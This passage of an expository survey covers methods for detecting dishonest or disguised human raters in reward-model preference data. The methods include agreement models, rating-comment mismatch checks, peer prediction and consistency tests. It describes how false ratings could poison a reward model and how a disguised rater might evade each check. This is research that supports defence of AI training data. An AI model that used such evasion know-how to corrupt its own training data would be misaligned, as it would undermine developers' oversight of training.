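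Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, do not assume that most raters are honest, but they require a manager to rate a small number of items. They explain why some trusted judgement is necessary. If 40% of raters score a set of items honestly, another 40% could submit the same scores with the items shuffled, so that item 3 gets the score that item 7 deserves. Each group would agree with itself equally well and make equally plausible errors, so the ratings alone could not show which group is honest. A manager could tell by rating a few of the items.

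Their method looks for large groups of raters who rank items alike. If at least 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, and the manager's ratings pick out the better one. The other raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. In theory the method tolerates any share of adversaries, provided the employer can set a minimum for the share who are reliable. The price is more work for everyone. If there are as many items as raters, the number of ratings that guarantees success grows in proportion to

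$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}$$

for each rater, where $\alpha$ is the reliable share, $\beta$ is the share of items to select as the best, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. Halving the reliable share multiplies each rater's workload by eight, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by sixteen. Steinhardt and colleagues think that fewer ratings would probably suffice. The manager's own workload grows more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$, and neither workload increases with the size of the project.

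For preference data, the trusted judgements would be a supervisor's choices on a sample of pairs. The method assumes that reliable raters rank items in roughly the same order as the supervisor, so their reliability would be judged by how closely their taste matches the supervisor's.

### Reliability scores in preference training

In their July 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene loop to change what a chatbot learns from disagreement. Standard training treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. Their method replaces the majority vote with the answer the loop finds most probable and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. It then gives each remaining pair a weight in DPO training. To calculate this weight, it averages the probabilities of correct answers in each rater's confusion matrix to get a reliability score, and uses the scores to weight the votes for A and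 B. If $H$ is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 when all votes agree and 1 when they split evenly, the weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight responds to agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two pair gets 0.51. The formula cannot give a weight below 0.5, so even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

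Differences in reliability affect this weight only modestly. If two raters with scores of 0.7 vote against one with 0.6, the lower-scoring rater has 30% of the weighted vote, compared with 33% if all three counted equally. Most of the method's protection against a bad rater must therefore come from replacing the majority vote. In a test that removed one component at a time, this replacement also accounted for more of the improvement than the weighting did.

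Huang and colleagues tested the method on two public preference datasets, with mixed results. The first, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. A Llama model trained on it with DPO saw its win rate against a GPT-4 model rise from 43.7% to 46.6% on a benchmark of difficult prompts, but a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had badly hurt performance. On the second dataset, a version of HelpSteer2, one training method had reduced the Llama model's win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%, and reliability weighting brought it back up to 25.6%.

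The method also changed which pairs the models learned from, because tied pairs were dropped. Ties made up 12% of the MultiPref pairs under equal voting and 29% once the reliability estimates were applied. Dropping them removes many of the close calls where a false choice is easiest to hide. It may also remove useful information, since corrupting close pairs in Wu's experiment did far more damage than corrupting clear ones.

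Huang and colleagues did not show that the method would catch a disguised rater. They studied inconsistent feedback and added no adversaries in their main experiments. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so they treated each label's position in the list as if it were one rater. This can reveal broad differences in scoring, but it cannot identify an individual who rates falsely.

One preference-based method does include a test with an adversary. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a model that updates its estimates as each new comparison arrives. It combines votes from people with judgements from language models, which tend to favour a response because it comes first or second. The model gives each person a confusion matrix and each pair of responses its own probabilities of A, B and a tie. In principle, this lets it separate disagreement over a close pair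 from a rater's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 simulated comparisons with one expert rater, one novice and two language-model judges, then added a rater who always answered A. The model estimated that the new rater would answer A with probability 1, regardless of the correct answer. The average uncertainty about the pairs rose only from 0.8176 to 0.8177, and the estimate of the expert's confusion matrix became slightly more accurate.

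This adversary was not disguised, however, because a supervisor could find someone who always answers A just by counting their votes. The result does show that one useless rater need not distort the estimates for everyone else. But BayesJudge assumes that a rater behaves the same way whatever a pair is about, which targeted false ratings violate by definition.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if raters must choose between A and B, nobody can work out from the votes how many of them saw no difference. If 60% choose A, for example, it may be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 35% prefer A, 15% prefer B, and the other half chose at random. An employer who allows ties has a better chance of distinguishing honest indecision from carelessness.

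### Too few shared pairs

Comparing raters requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, which multiplies the cost. Huang and colleagues found very few public preference datasets with more than one judgement per pair. If each pair has only one rater, researchers cannot calculate agreement rates.

Even when raters overlap, any two of them may share little work. Suppose a project has 100,000 pairs and 100 raters, and three raters chosen at random judge each pair. Each rater then judges 3,000 pairs but shares only about 61 with any particular colleague. An agreement rate based on 61 pairs has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is more than the four-point gap that separated the disguised rater from honest ones in the earlier example. Combining the comparisons with all 99 colleagues reduces the error to less than one point, so the disguised rater would stand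 out as less reliable than average but would still look the same as a tired rater.

Raters who have judged few pairs are harder to assess. In MultiPref, most reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but some were below 0.4. Huang and colleagues traced the low scores mainly to raters who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. Dismissing everyone with a low score would therefore mostly remove newcomers. The difficulty of the pairs also affects the scores, because the Dawid-Skene model has no term for it. A rater who happens to receive many close pairs will disagree with colleagues more often and appear less reliable.

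Both problems are worse when few raters cover a subject. In the earlier example of 200 pairs about one medicine, suppose three of the five medically trained raters judge each pair. The two dishonest raters will be together on about 60 of the panels, and can outvote the honest rater on any of them. Most of the project's other raters are honest, but they can't help because they don't judge these pairs. This is why Ma and Olshevsky's guarantee limits the number of adversaries among each rater's partners, not just in the whole project.

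### When an honest minority looks like an error

Agreement measures how far a rater follows the consensus, and honest people can depart from it for good reasons. Consider a careful rater with an $a$ of 0.8 who honestly holds the opposite view from the majority on a fifth of the pairs. On those pairs their $a$ is −0.8, so overall it is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0.48$$

A rater who deliberately reverses a fifth of their choices gets the same value, and so does a careless rater who tosses a coin on 40% of the pairs. All three appear to be 74% accurate.

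Zhang and colleagues found a real example in SummEval, a dataset of news summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. They turned the scores into 1,000 comparisons and tried to predict each person's choices from those of the other seven. With human votes alone, their model predicted 68.9% of the crowdworkers' choices but only 43.7% of the experts'. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched about 45% of all the votes. The five crowdworkers dominated the consensus, so the experts looked unreliable. When the model also used judgements from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it predicted 65.3% of the experts' choices and 42.3% of the crowdworkers'. The experts were no more reliable than before, but the added judgements had moved the consensus closer to their view.

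Methods designed for coordinated adversaries could make this problem worse. People who share an opinion tend to depart from the majority on the same pairs, which breaks the independence assumption as collusion does. A method that sorts raters into two groups may therefore separate them by opinion and treat the smaller group as adversaries. Removing those raters would make the reward model less representative. Trusting one known rater does not solve this, because if that rater holds the minority view, the method will treat the majority as adversaries.

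## Comparing a rater's scores with their written comments

Agreement rates cannot show whether a rater who disagrees with the majority is honest, but written comments sometimes can. Suppose most raters prefer the more accurate of two responses, but one rater prefers the friendlier one. If that rater's comment praises the friendly tone, the rating is at least consistent with the comment. If it praises the accuracy of the response they rated lower, either the rating or the comment is wrong. A rating-comment mismatch is a case like the second, in which the comment implies a different rating from the one given.

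An employer can check whether a rater's scores match their comments even when only one person judges each pair, as in most public preference datasets. Colluding colleagues can't distort the result, because the check doesn't use anyone else's scores.

### Inferring the rating from the comment

A large project produces too many comments for supervisors to read, so a language model has to do the reading. The check has five steps:

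1. Hide the rating, and remove any words in the comment that state the verdict.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the two responses and the rest of the comment, and have it infer the rating.
3. Subtract the inferred rating from the rating given.
4. For each rater, average the sizes of these differences.
5. Sort the pairs by topic, and test whether the rater's differences on any one topic lean one way.

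Take the earlier question about why the sky is blue, and a scale from −3 (response A is much better) to 3 (response B is much better). A rater gives the pair a 1, slightly favouring B, but comments that A explains the scattering of light correctly while B is wrong about the sea. The comment implies a rating of about −2, so the difference is 3. If $r_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gave pair $i$, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the inferred rating, steps 3 and 4 calculate

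$$d_{ij} = r_{ij} - \hat r_{ij}, \qquad M_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i |d_{ij}|$$

where $n_j$ is the number of pairs the rater judged. A high $M_j$ can have many causes. The rater may be lying, but may also write vaguely, click the wrong button, or believe that −3 means B is much better.

Step 5 separates a motive from sloppy writing, because it takes the direction of each difference into account. Suppose the topic is one company's medicine. Let $s_i$ be 1 if response B is more favourable to the medicine and −1 if response A is. For rater $j$ and the pairs on topic $k$, the lean is

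$$Z_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i\in k} s_i\, d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in k} d_{ij}^2}}$$

If each difference were equally likely to fall either way, $Z$ would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A sloppy writer with ten mismatches of three points each might have six that favour the medicine and four that don't, for a $Z$ of 0.6. A disguised rater who always favours the medicine would have all ten on one side, for a $Z$ of 3.2. By chance, all ten would fall on the same side only twice in 1,024 cases on average. Both raters have the same total of mismatches, so step 4 alone could not tell them apart.

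Innocent differences between scores and comments may fall more often in one direction than the other. Some people write strong criticism but give mild ratings, and if the responses favouring the medicine are usually the worse ones, this habit will look like a lean towards the medicine. The language model may also consistently misread comments on a sensitive subject in one direction. An employer can correct for both by comparing the rater's lean with their lean on other topics and with colleagues' lean on the same topic.

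If a rater's scores still differ from their comments in a consistent direction after these comparisons, the cause could be innocent. For example, a rater may find one medical answer more useful but choose the other because the guidelines favour answers that refer people to a doctor. If the comment gives the rater's own opinion and the rating follows the rule, the two will disagree in the same direction every time. The employer also has to choose which topics to test, and may not think of the one the disguised rater cares about.

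The language model may also infer the rating from the two responses instead of from the comment. It would then report a mismatch whenever a rater preferred the response that the model rates lower, and honest people with minority views would come under suspicion again. The model needs the responses to connect a comment such as "it uses the wrong units" to one of them, so a better precaution than leaving them out is to have the model predict each rating twice, once with the comment and once without. If the comment doesn't change the prediction, the employer should disregard any mismatch on that pair.

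There appears to be no published test of this check on disguised raters in reward-model data. Researchers could partly test it by reversing some of the ratings in a public dataset and leaving the comments alone. This would imitate only raters who falsify the rating but comment honestly, and a rater can also write the comment to match the false rating. Still, a disguised rater has some reason to comment honestly. Standard reward-model training ignores comments, so the false rating still has its effect, and a supervisor who reads a sample of the comments will find them sensible.

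### Preference datasets with written reasons

The check needs a written reason for each rating, and a few public preference datasets include them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the data company Scale AI assigned each pair to three to five raters, and the published dataset contains 24,698 of their reasons, averaging 483 characters. In more than 92% of the original reasons, raters stated the verdict outright, usually in the first sentence, such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Step 1 has to remove this sentence because a language model could copy the rating from it.

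Removing the verdict can also remove part of the reason, because nearly half of these sentences go on to explain the choice with the word "because". The remaining text varies in usefulness. In one example from the project's guidelines, the reason is that the prompt asked for lower-case list markers and Response 2 used capitals, so a language model could work out the verdict. In another, the reason is that both responses are correct and the style of "the better response" is preferable. Without the opening sentence, nothing identifies which response that is.

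The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, discarded the rest as outliers, and left out the 10% of pairs on which even those three ratings differed by more than two points. They also dropped the 7.6% of reasons that contained no verdict. None of these filters compares a reason with its rating, so contradictory reasons could remain. Some of the dropped reasons called the two responses equally good, and these may also have been mismatches because the rating scale had no option for a tie.

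Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a larger successor with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. They asked raters for shorter reasons, of 10 to 50 words, and required the first sentence to restate the verdict. The reasons average 215 characters. If the first sentence is about as long as in the earlier dataset, where it averaged 106 characters, removing it leaves roughly half of the reason. Wang and colleagues again removed outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements. Like the earlier filters, these compare ratings only with other ratings. An employer using the comment check would need to run it before such filtering, which may discard the ratings that a disguised rater falsified.

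The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* offer another way to run the check. Raters choose between two responses, but they also score each one for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and explain that score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response. A language model could infer a helpfulness score from each explanation and compare the gap between the inferred scores with the stated preference. Some contradictions would be visible without a language model, because the guidelines allow "much better" only when the helpfulness scores differ by at least two points, and "slightly better" only when they differ by at most one. A disguised rater would have to keep three ratings and three pieces of writing consistent.

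The Community Alignment dataset, released for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), also includes written reasons. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the judgements come with an explanation of the choice. Each rater took part in many conversations, which helps when checking for a pattern in one person's work. However, the check doesn't work on ratings without an explanation. If a project let raters decide when to explain their choices, a disguised rater could comment on the honest ratings and leave the false ones unexplained.

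Writing reasons takes raters time and may do little to improve the reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that a model trained to write out a full reason along with its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while a version trained to name only the better response scored 90.0. An employer may therefore have to justify the expense of collecting reasons mainly by what they reveal about the raters.

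### Evidence from online reviews

Online reviews pair a star rating with a written opinion, and researchers have used disagreements between the two to look for fakes. Mukherjee, Dutta and Weikum (2017) infer a rating from a review's words in *Credible Review Detection with Limited Information using Consistency Features*. Their method first learns from many reviews which words relate to the same aspect of a product or hotel, and whether they express approval or disapproval. "Free" is neutral by itself but counts as praise beside "wi-fi". The method then adds up the approval and disapproval in each review and measures how far the result is from the star rating.

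This difference is one of five kinds of consistency feature. The others look at which aspects a review discusses, how extreme its opinion is, whether it arrived in a burst of reviews of the same item, and whether its description contradicts what other people wrote. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the features, using reviews already labeled credible or not credible, so the full method needs labels. Comparing stars with text would work without labels, but they tested that comparison only together with the other features.

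Using only the consistency features, the classifier correctly classified 76.5% of a set of Yelp reviews and 80.1% of a set of TripAdvisor reviews. Half of each set was fake or suspect, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The Yelp figure measures agreement with the website's own spam filter, which supplied the labels and presumably makes mistakes. Paid workers wrote the TripAdvisor fakes after studying what each hotel offered. A classifier that looked only at individual words and two-word phrases did better on the TripAdvisor set, at 88.4%, and adding the consistency features raised this only to 89.3%. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that such well-prepared fakes contained few contradictions.

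These results may not carry over to reward-model data, because fake reviewers have a different aim. Someone paid to promote a hotel has to persuade readers, so their glowing review matches their five-star rating. A disguised rater only needs the rating to be false, so if disguised raters leave their comments honest, mismatches between ratings and comments could be more revealing in preference data than in reviews.

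### How often honest ratings and comments disagree

Scores and comments often disagree even when the reviewer has no apparent reason to deceive. In *Fault of Our Stars* (June 2026), Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues studied 16,156 English-language reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. They sorted the star ratings into negative, neutral and positive, had a language model sort the texts the same way, and found that the two disagreed in 18.6% of reviews. The rate ranged from 12.8% for national parks to 26.3% for museums. Most mismatches were mild. In 38% of them, a positive text came with three stars, and in another 28%, a neutral text came with four or five stars.

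Some of the 18.6% may be errors by the language model, which was trained on tweets and classified only 83% of 300 test reviews correctly. Nobody checked the mismatches by hand. However, an earlier study, *Fault in your stars* (Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues, 2017), found a similar rate using human readers. Three people read 8,600 reviews of ten Android apps with the stars hidden and assigned their own. About 20% of the original ratings fell in a different category from the readers' ratings, ranging from 16% to 24% across the apps.

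Aralikatte and colleagues suggest some innocent causes for the mismatches. New users may confuse one star with five, and others rate an app highly, run into a problem after an update and describe it without changing the stars. In their survey, 65% of users said they never update the rating when they revise a review. Neither study established that its reviewers were honest, so a few of the mismatches could be deliberate.

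To see what rates like these would mean for an employer, suppose a project has 980 honest raters and 20 disguised ones, who write 50 comments each. Honest raters produce a mismatch 18.6% of the time, as in the tourism reviews, and disguised raters 35% of the time. The 35% is an assumption. It is about what one would see if a disguised rater falsified one rating in five, always commented honestly, and otherwise produced mismatches at the usual rate. The employer flags anyone with 15 or more mismatches. If each comment has the same chance $p$ of being a mismatch, the probability of reaching this threshold is

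$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{50-k}$$

With a threshold of 15 mismatches, the chance of being flagged is 81% for a disguised rater and 3.5% for an honest one. The employer would catch about 16 of the 20 disguised raters but would also flag about 34 honest people. Two-thirds of the flagged raters would be honest, despite the low false positive rate, because honest raters outnumber disguised ones by 49 to 1. Raising the threshold to 20 would clear nearly all the honest raters but catch only five or six of the disguised ones. A more cautious disguised rater, who falsified one rating in ten, would produce mismatches about 27% of the time. The employer would catch only seven out of 20 such raters with the threshold at 15.

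Fifty comments is also a generous assumption. The judgements in *HelpSteer3-Preference* work out at roughly 20 to 30 per rater.

The calculation treats all honest raters alike, which makes the check look better than it is. Suppose half of the honest raters work on subjects with the museums' mismatch rate of 26.3% and the other half on subjects with the national parks' rate of 12.8%. The average hardly changes, but the number of honest raters flagged rises from 34 to about 160, nearly all of them from the group with the higher rate. Individual habits matter too. Abaiyan and colleagues found that people who had posted more than 100 reviews were nearly twice as likely as novices to produce a mismatch, perhaps because experienced reviewers reserve high ratings for exceptional places. The employer should therefore compare raters with others who judged similar pairs, and shouldn't assume that experience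 lowers the rate.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to count only complete reversals, in which the comment favours one response and the rating favours the other. Few mismatches in the review studies were this severe. About 2% of the tourism reviews and 5.7% of the app reviews combined a positive text with a negative rating or the reverse. If the innocent reversal rate were 2%, an employer who flagged anyone with five or more reversals in 50 comments would catch about 14 of 20 disguised raters who falsified one rating in ten, and would also flag about three honest people. If the innocent rate were 5.7%, the same threshold would flag about 150 honest people. An employer would need to know the rate for preference data before choosing a threshold, and it can't be inferred from the review studies.

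Testing whether a rater's mismatches favour one side on a single topic could work even better. Suppose that ten of each rater's 50 comments concern the medicine, and the disguised raters falsify five of those ten ratings, always in its favour. The employer flags anyone with at least five mismatches that favour the medicine. This rule would catch all 20 disguised raters, as long as they commented honestly. If innocent mismatches occur 18.6% of the time and are equally likely to favour or count against the medicine, about one of the 980 honest raters would be flagged by chance.

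This result depends on the employer suspecting the medicine in advance. An employer who instead divided the 50 comments into five topics and checked each for a lean in either direction would flag about 12 honest raters. The assumption that innocent mismatches are equally common in both directions is also doubtful. Among the reversals in the app reviews, negative texts with high ratings outnumbered positive texts with low ratings by 414 to 73.

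### Reasons for choices that people did not make

A comment that matches the rating can also mislead an employer, because people can give plausible reasons for choices they never made. Wu showed this with 50 people from the research recruitment website Prolific. Each person read 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better response in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the person had rejected.

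Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. They did not object to the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so not all of them were fooled. The reasons people wrote for swapped choices, when they hadn't noticed the swap, were indistinguishable in length and timing from the reasons they wrote for their real choices.

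In one case, a participant chose a response that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

Wu also checked which response each of the 200 reasons described. Of these reasons, 21% described the response Wu had swapped in, and 34.5% still described the response the person had originally chosen, even though the person did not report a swap. Another 35.5%, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to connect with either response. The remaining 9% were the open objections.

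Language models sorted the reasons by reading each one alongside both responses, without knowing whether the participant had reported the swap, and a manual check followed. This is close to step 2 of the comment check, so the figures give a rough idea of how often a comment could expose a recorded choice that the rater did not make. In 43.5% of cases, the participant either objected openly or gave a reason that described the original choice. In the other 56.5%, the reason either supported the wrong choice or gave no indication.

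However, Wu's participants are only loosely comparable to disguised raters, who know which of their ratings are false, because the participants were not trying to hide anything. The page also showed only one response, while professional rating tools often show both throughout, which could make a swap easier to notice. Wu sorted only the reasons from swapped pages, so we cannot tell how often a reason for a real choice would cause a false alarm by seeming to describe the rejected response.

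Vague reasons have a partial remedy. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines tell raters to avoid vague statements, and an employer can send back a comment that would fit any pair of responses. Invented reasons are harder to deal with because the person who writes one may sincerely believe it. Wu cites an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one, but explained their choice by supposed differences in the stockings, and no one mentioned position. If sincere people can explain a choice without knowing what caused it, a disguised rater should have little trouble making up reasons for a false one.

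### Comparing comments across raters

When several people comment on the same pair, an employer can also compare their comments with one another, which might catch a disguised rater whose comment matches the false rating. Suppose one response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and a disguised rater prefers it and praises its clear layout. The comment fits the rating but doesn't mention the dose, which careful raters probably would.

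Peer prediction is a family of methods that score a person's report by how well it predicts what someone else reports about the same thing. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to written text. A logarithmic score shows how this can work. A language model reads rater $i$'s comment, $x_i$, and estimates how probable it makes rater $j$'s comment, $x_j$. Rater $i$'s score is then

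$$S_i = \log \frac{P(x_j \mid x_i)}{P(x_j)}$$

The score is positive if the first comment makes the second more probable, and an empty comment scores zero. Suppose that 20% of comments on pairs like this one mention a dangerous dose, and that the chance of a second rater mentioning it is 60% if the first rater does and 10% if the first rater doesn't. If the score considers only whether a comment mentions the dose and uses natural logarithms, a rater who notices the dose and mentions it scores 0.38 on average. A rater who notices it but leaves it out scores −0.37 on average, because the other rater will probably mention it.

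Averaged over many pairs, an honest rater's score equals the mutual information between the two comments, written $I(X_i;X_j)$, which measures how much one comment reveals about the other. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* proves a result of the same form for its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism. If the other rater is careful and truthful, a careful and truthful rater outscores one who makes no effort by at least

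$$I(X_i;X_j) - \epsilon$$

on average, where $\epsilon$ is an allowance for error. No untruthful way of reporting can raise the average score by more than $\epsilon$. Raters who only skim the responses also lose, by roughly the amount of information that careful reading would have added.

Two comments can resemble each other just because they summarise the same responses. A second version, the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism, therefore counts only the information that the comments share beyond a synopsis. For preference data, the synopsis could be the prompt and the two responses. A rater would then earn little by paraphrasing a response, and more by noticing a flaw that another careful reader also noticed.

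Some existing datasets have enough overlap between raters to try this. Most pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* come with written reasons from about three raters. The Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues includes 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, though not everyone explained their choice.

Like other comparisons among raters, the guarantee depends on the other person being honest. Two colluders who agree to praise the layout would predict each other's comments well. An honest rater who notices something that others miss may score badly, like the experts among the crowdworkers in SummEval. The proofs also apply only to raters who want a high score. A disguised rater who cares more about changing the model can accept a lower one, particularly if they falsify only a few ratings and earn good scores on the rest.

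## Other signals: personal stakes, repeated questions, work records and effects on the reward model

A disguised rater who agrees with colleagues at the usual rate and writes sensible comments may still be detectable. An employer can consider what the rater stands to gain, ask the same question again later, record how the rater works, or measure how each choice changes the reward model. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from studies of students, office workers and survey respondents. The experiments on preference data mostly concern honest inconsistency or simulated bias.

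### Ratings where the rater stands to gain

A rater who lies for gain has no reason to lie about every item, so an employer that knows which items the rater has a stake in can compare their judgements on those items with their judgements on the rest. Peer assessment suits this test because each grader has a known interest in their own work ranking above the work they grade.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, proposed a test for settings in which each person ranks a few of the others' works and a fixed rule combines the rankings into a final order. An honest ranking should not depend on which work the person wrote. The test has four steps:

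1. Take the final position of each person's own work, and subtract the average position it would have reached if that person had ranked the others at random.
2. Add up these differences. Position 1 is the best, so a very negative total means that people's rankings tended to help their own works.
3. Reassign authorship at random many times, as if each person had written some other work that they did not rank, and recalculate the total each time.
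4. Report manipulation if the real total is lower than about 95% of the recalculated ones.

If $\Lambda_i(\pi)$ is the final position of person $i$'s work when they submit ranking $\pi$ and everyone else's ranking stays the same, the total is

$$\tau = \sum_i \Big(\Lambda_i(\pi_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Lambda_i(\tilde\pi_i)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the ranking the person gave and $\tilde\pi_i$ is a random one. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, provided that the organiser assigns works at random and that people's honest errors are unrelated to what they wrote. It needs no theory of how cheats behave.

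In a test, 55 students from a graduate course played a ranking game and were told to cheat. Each student played as one of 20 players, received a value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four other players and ranked those four. The opponents were programs that ranked honestly in the first four rounds and the other students in the fifth. At first, half of the students whose cheating strategy could be classified reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% put the players with values furthest from their own first and those with the closest values last. For example, a student with a value of 10 would rank players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

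The researchers then drew 1,000 random groups of 20 students and counted how often the test detected manipulation. They ran the test once with only the students' rankings, which makes that version label-free, and once with a set of impartial rankings in place of the other players' rankings.

| Share of groups in which the test detected manipulation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
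|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Label-free | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Nearly all the students cheated in every round, yet in rounds 2 and 4 the label-free version did worse than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. This is because the test detects only cheating that works. The label-free version measures success against the other players' rankings, which were also dishonest here, and a strategy that beats honest opponents may not help against other cheaters. Using impartial rankings solves this problem. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low figures in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of players to one another. When they simulated the same strategies under many other assignments, the version with impartial rankings detected cheating in that round too.

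A rating project would presumably have many honest people and few cheats. In simulations that included honest players, the label-free version's detection rate could rise or fall as their share grew, depending on the cheats' strategy. The test shows only whether the group as a whole contains manipulation. It does not identify individual cheats, which Stelmakh and colleagues regard as an advantage.

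A study of real ratings found a subtler pattern. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, examined 7,778 ratings among 153 employees of a Chinese professional services firm. Every employee scored everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to score in the top half of those at the same level and also meet objective requirements, such as attendance and length of service. Colleagues at the same level were therefore rivals, and the most threatening ones were those who already met the requirements. The researchers fitted the equation

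$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Peer} + \beta_2\,\text{Qual} + \beta_3\,(\text{Peer}\times\text{Qual}) + \text{controls}$$

Here $R$ is the score, Peer is 1 if the two people are at the same level, and Qual is 1 if the person being scored meets the requirements. The controls account for differences between years, departments, ranks and the people being scored. If rivalry made no difference, meeting the requirements would affect everyone's scores equally and $\beta_3$ would be zero. The estimates were 0.436 for $\beta_1$, 0.165 for $\beta_2$ and −0.493 for $\beta_3$.

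Colleagues at other levels therefore gave a person 0.165 points more for meeting the requirements, while colleagues at the same level gave 0.328 points less. These same-level rivals scored people who did not yet qualify 0.436 points higher than other colleagues did. Huang and colleagues suggest that this generosity may disguise the harsh scoring. A supervisor who checked only the average score people gave their rivals could have missed the pattern, because the generous scores partly offset the harsh ones. However, the equation describes an average over many people, so it cannot identify an individual who cheated. Employees may also honestly expect more of a colleague who is ready for promotion.

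An employer could make the same comparison with preference data. Suppose raters who own shares in a medicine's manufacturer pick the response more favourable to that medicine 70% of the time, compared with 55% for other raters. On pairs about similar medicines from other companies, the figures are 54% and 50%. The gap between shareholders and other raters is 15 points for the medicine the shareholders have money in and 4 points for the similar medicines, so 11 points are not explained by a more favourable view of medicines in general.

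It is hard to find out who has a stake. A rater might own shares in a company that the responses discuss, take payments from it, work for a rival AI developer or belong to a political campaign. The organiser of a peer assessment knows who wrote what, but an employer with thousands of contractors usually has no list of their investments or clients, and a paid manipulator will not disclose theirs. A rater's strong convictions may not be recorded anywhere. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst response had no particular subject in mind, so there would be no single topic on which to compare their ratings with their ratings on other topics.

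Even when the employer knows about a stake, too few people may share it. If one rater in 100 owns the shares, the most suspicious result is that this rater favours the medicine more than the other 99 do, but some rater always has to rank first. Honest opinion can also follow the stake, because people tend to invest in companies whose products they think are good, and this breaks the assumption that honest errors are unrelated to the stake. Stelmakh and colleagues also warn that applying such a test selectively to one group of people can lead to discriminatory conclusions. This is a danger if an employer guesses people's stakes from their nationality or politics.

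### Asking the same question twice

An employer can test a rater's consistency without knowing their interests by showing them the same item again some weeks later. If $r_{ij}$ and $r'_{ij}$ are the two scores that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on a 100-point scale, and $n_j$ is the number of repeated items, a simple measure of consistency is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \big[\,|r_{ij}-r'_{ij}| < 15\,\big]$$

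where the bracket is 1 if the two scores differ by less than 15 points and 0 otherwise. Variants of the test change the wording of the item, or swap the order of the two responses in a pair.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used the 15-point limit to measure how consistent raters are in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and some happened to score the same exchange more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, and some prompts closely resembled one another. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

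The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. On the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to another version of the same request.

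PRISM examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. It classified 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give when they have no opinion. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time. For instance, a rater who scored a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity at 87 and later at 54 may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled view. The classification relied on the researchers' own judgement of whether a stable opinion was plausible.

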